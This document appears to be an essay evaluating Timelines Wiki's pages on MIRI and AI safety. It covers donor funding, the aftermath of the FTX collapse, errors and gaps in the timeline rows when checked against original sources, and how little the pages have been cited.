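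Cryptocurrency also drove MIRI's income from other donors. Its 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, including $763,970 in Ethereum from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the currency. The next two fundraisers raised $951,817 and $601,120. In a post about the 2019 result, MIRI suggested that lower cryptocurrency prices had reduced donations, as had its own secrecy, which made its research hard for donors to evaluate. In May 2021 it announced two cryptocurrency gifts, $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Buterin, which together exceeded the total of its four grants from Open Philanthropy.

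The AI safety page follows the collapse of FTX, the exchange behind the Future Fund, almost day by day. On November 10, 2022, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The same day, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing new grants in this area. On November 13 a small non-profit called Nonlinear offered emergency money to people who had lost their funding, and on November 15 Open Philanthropy invited them to apply. By November 21 it had announced an essay contest to replace one the Future Fund had been running. These entries show how dependent AI safety had become on a few donors and how quickly the remaining ones had to step in.

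Later rows cover the movement's reputation. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its AI Safety Institute because they feared his association with effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. He got the job in April.

### The rest of the wiki

At least 15 of the hundreds of timelines on Timelines Wiki cover AI organisations, products or concepts, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, large language models and robotics. As a rough estimate, AI probably accounts for a tenth of the wiki's timelines or less.

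Some of the others cover causes that effective altruists care about, such as global health, animal welfare and the suffering of wild animals. Many have no connection to the movement, like those on BART trains, Y Combinator and Indian food.

The timeline of nuclear risk, which Sanchez finished in December 2023, shows how ambitious the newer pages can be. *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik* lists a $1,500 payment for it, about seven times what Rice earned for the timeline of effective altruism. Naik would normally have paid $750, but his agreement under the Future Fund's regranting programme doubled that.

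## How accurate are the timelines, and who uses them?

The MIRI page is a good one to test because MIRI has published its own account of many of the same events. Comparing fourteen of the page's rows with original documents gives mixed results. The sample is small, and several of the rows looked doubtful before they were checked, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the page or the wiki.

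### Early rows

Four of the rows fall within the page's period of focused coverage, which ends in November 2021. Three of them are correct. MIRI's (2024) strategy update gives the same founding year, 2000, and the same three founders. MIRI (2016) announced Malo Bourgon's promotion to chief operating officer on March 30, 2016, which matches the timeline. On October 11 of that year, MIRI (2016) invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum for a session the next day, which is also the date in the timeline.

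The fourth row, on MIRI's strategy post of December 2020, is too mild. It describes slow progress on the research begun in 2017 and a need to change course, which a reader would probably take to mean a delay. In the post, Nate Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

### Late rows

The ten later rows were less accurate. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's account of his differences with Yudkowsky, came out on June 19, 2022. The timeline dates it to June 19, 2023, and its footnotes give August 10, 2023. Christiano was responding to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which the timeline correctly dates to June 5, 2022. The error makes his response appear to come a year later instead of two weeks later, and after the release of ChatGPT.

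The row on the 2024 strategy update wrongly describes it as a "shift towards more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation". In the update, MIRI listed three objectives it had adopted in 2023: policy, communications and research. It expected policy and communications to take priority over research, and it had become more pessimistic that technical work on alignment would produce results in time.

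The update comes closest to the row's description in a footnote, where Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagrees with this choice. She thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers. The row also cites *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), which contradicts the row by describing public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. The row's date, January 14, is probably at least a day late, because a weekly AI roundup from January 13 links to the update.

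The timeline has the right people and titles for the 2023 leadership change, but it wrongly dates the change to April. According to MIRI, Bourgon started as chief executive on a trial basis in February and took the post officially in June. The timeline's own footnote dates the public announcement to October. The row describes the change as significant, but Soares, who handed over the top job, described it as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo". Bourgon had been running the organisation day to day for years.

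Another row, for June 7, 2024, describes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as criticising Daniel Kokotajlo's reading of Leopold Aschenbrenner on "situational awareness in AI". Bensinger was actually responding to Aschenbrenner, whose report on the approach of superintelligence was titled *Situational Awareness*. Bensinger agreed that superintelligence might be only 5 to 15 years away, but thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to be able to control it by then. The post's title, given in the footnote, includes Aschenbrenner's name, so the writer of the row may have misunderstood the title and not read much further. The footnote also dates the post to May 2023, more than a year before the report came out.

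The timeline lists the launch of MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project twice, on November 29, 2021 and on April 25, 2022. The project offered money for a collection of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to be used as training material for language models. The April date is wrong, because a footnote to the first row shows that the announcement was accessed on December 2, 2021, almost five months earlier.

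A row for July 2022, which says that MIRI paused both its newsletter and its public communications, is half right. Stewart confirms that the newsletter stopped but doesn't mention a wider pause. The strategy update doesn't mention one either, and it lists writing up MIRI's views among the organization's main activities in 2021 and 2022.

The remaining four late rows are accurate. The row on the new technical governance team follows Stewart's newsletter almost word for word. The row for May 29, 2024 correctly reports the aim of MIRI's published communications strategy (MIRI 2024). The rows for Yudkowsky's *Bankless* podcast interview in February 2023 and his *Time* article that March have the right months.

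All six faulty late rows cite pages accessed between September 2 and 6, 2024. The rows on the governance team and the communications strategy have footnotes from the same days, while the footnotes for the podcast and the *Time* article date from April and May of that year. This suggests that the errors came from one burst of editing in September. Readers learn from the coverage notice that later events may be missing, but not that the later rows may be less reliable.

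### What the footnotes add

The footnotes are most useful where the sources disagree. The timeline dates the theft of about $118,000 from MIRI to 2009, but a footnote quotes a comment by Luke Muehlhauser that dates it to 2010.

The earlier year is almost certainly right. The institute reported on its 2009 tax return that in November of that year it had discovered a "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor". A police log from December 2009 also records an arrest over a loss at the institute. Muehlhauser didn't arrive until 2011, and he was making a point about how poorly the institute had monitored its money, so he had less reason to be careful about the year.

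The sources differ on other details. The tax return mentions a contractor, but in a 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky's criticism, the institute blamed two former employees. The timeline includes both versions in separate rows. The police log lists the loss as $51,000, less than half the total, which might be one person's share. By July 2012, the institute had won court judgments against both people for the full amount and recovered several thousand dollars.

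A reader can work most of this out from the page, because the footnotes quote the relevant passages. But the rows don't mention the conflict over the year, so anyone who skips the footnotes will miss it.

The footnotes also contain errors. One dates a 2009 blog post to the year 1009, which is harmless, but others leave the correct date in doubt. The row for MIRI's turn to mathematical research is dated April 13, 2013, while its footnote gives December 11, 2013. The row for Singularity University's takeover of the Singularity Summit is dated December 6, 2012, while its footnote gives December 9.

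Comparing one timeline with another may not reveal such mistakes. Timelines Wiki's AI safety and MIRI pages use the same wording for several events, including MIRI's founding and Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. The writers have clearly copied rows between pages, so matching entries may reflect only one person's reading of one source.

### What is missing

The EA Forum's reference entry on MIRI lists totals for three of MIRI's funders as of July 2022. Comparing them with the sums of the timeline's rows for the same funders gives a rough test of how complete the timeline's financial coverage is.

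| Funder | Total in the EA Forum's entry | Total of the timeline's rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | Over $14.7 million | $14,066,250 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Nearly $900,000 | $883,000 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | Over $670,000 | $150,000 |

The timeline includes nearly all the money from the first two funders. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund includes gifts that Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb made on its recommendation. The timeline has no row for a June 2018 Open Philanthropy grant for an AI safety retraining programme. It also includes less than a quarter of the money from Effective Altruism Funds, which distributes pooled donations, because it omits the grants of July and November 2018. These gaps fall within the period of focused coverage, so even for that period the sum of the rows isn't a reliable measure of MIRI's income.

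The "big picture" section is out of date. Its "2013–present" period describes MIRI as putting less effort into public outreach and concentrating on mathematics. That was fair when Issa Rice wrote the page in 2017, but it is now close to the reverse of what MIRI does. In its 2024 update, MIRI described 2017 to 2020 as a distinct phase, when it worked mainly on "engineering-heavy" alignment research. The big picture has no period for this work, though the full timeline has rows about it.

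The page also covers little of MIRI's influence outside its own circle. Its row on Yudkowsky's *Time* article mentions the more than 250 comments on LessWrong, but omits that, according to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on *Time*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a United States Senate forum on the risks of AI. MIRI wrote about this in both its strategy update and its newsletter, and saw it as a sign of how far the debate had moved. The timeline has no row for the Senate invitation, although it has one for Bensinger's forum post.

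For the same reason, the charts are of little use for judging MIRI's recent standing. The book data run through 2019, the Google Scholar counts through 2020, and the Google Trends chart and Wikipedia page views to early 2021. None reaches 2023, when MIRI began its campaign to win over the public and policymakers.

The page's list of missing items is also out of date. It still has notes to consider adding fundraisers and the largest donations, including those from Tallinn and Peter Thiel, although the table now has rows for several of these. The page also lists when Thiel made a big donation among the sample questions that readers can't answer, but one row covers the 2005–2006 fundraiser in which he matched gifts of up to $100,000. Other notes still apply, since the page has no row for the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil only in a reminder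 to add him.

Updates depend on whether one of a few people has time. In December 2024 Naik noted that he wanted some improvements that Hith, the contributor then expanding the page, might not have time left to make, and that he or someone else might make them later. The page's rows stop in June 2024. One mentions MIRI's plan to produce a book for general readers, but none covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025.

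The AI safety page has had more recent additions, but they are patchy. An older description of the page includes a notice that focused coverage ended in November 2022. The notice no longer seems to be there, but readers still need the warning because the page covers 2024 thinly.

The people who choose the events are also close to the organisations they write about. According to a working note on the MIRI page, Naik once did contract work with Muehlhauser that MIRI sponsored. Rice has done paid work for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave MIRI $900,000 in two grants in 2019 and 2020.

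These ties do not appear to have made the page flattering. It covers the theft, Karnofsky's case against recommending MIRI to donors, and a programming language that MIRI abandoned in 2003. It also has a row on Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, who explained in 2017 why he found other approaches more promising than MIRI's main line of research. The bias is more in whose opinions the page includes. Most of the critics on it work for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, or write on LessWrong. It has much less on what university AI researchers or government officials thought of MIRI.

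Naik and Rice are unusually open. They name the writers, publish the payments and keep their unfinished notes public. These disclosures make it easier to guess where a page will be weak, but they don't make individual rows more accurate. The faulty rows from 2024 appeared on a page that had all of these disclosures.

### Readers and citations

The public response to the MIRI timeline was slight, and no outsider seems to have reviewed it. The timeline includes a row for its own release, dated July 14, 2017, with the event type "Outside review". Rice posted a link to it on LessWrong the next day, and the post has 9 points and no comments. LessWrong was fairly quiet that summer, but a July 16 post on Christiano's research agenda drew 16 comments.

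Private responses may have been more useful, since Rice could hardly have found the details in Amy Willey Labenz's message elsewhere. The page views shown on the MIRI timeline are for Wikipedia's article about MIRI, so they don't measure the timeline's readership.

The EA Forum's entry on MIRI lists the MIRI timeline among its references. In the summer of 2022 an editor changed the listed author from Rice to "Rice et al." and noted that the timeline had been updated on June 19, so at least one person was following the changes. But the entry cites the institute's own pages for MIRI's founding and change of name, which suggests that its editors treated the timeline as further reading and relied on original sources for facts.

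Pablo Stafforini, a writer in the effective altruism movement, lists Timelines Wiki's MIRI and AI safety pages in his online bibliography, dating them June 30 and July 25, 2017, respectively. He credits both to Rice alone, although Naik greatly expanded the AI safety page. One of the editors of the EA Forum entry signs as "Pablo". This is probably Stafforini, in which case the two citations may reflect one person's interest in the wiki.

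A LessWrong user also used the timeline in an argument about MIRI's original purpose, quoting the institute's first stated mission from it alongside a video in which Yudkowsky describes his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one. The timeline was a reliable source for the wording because its row quotes the tax form.
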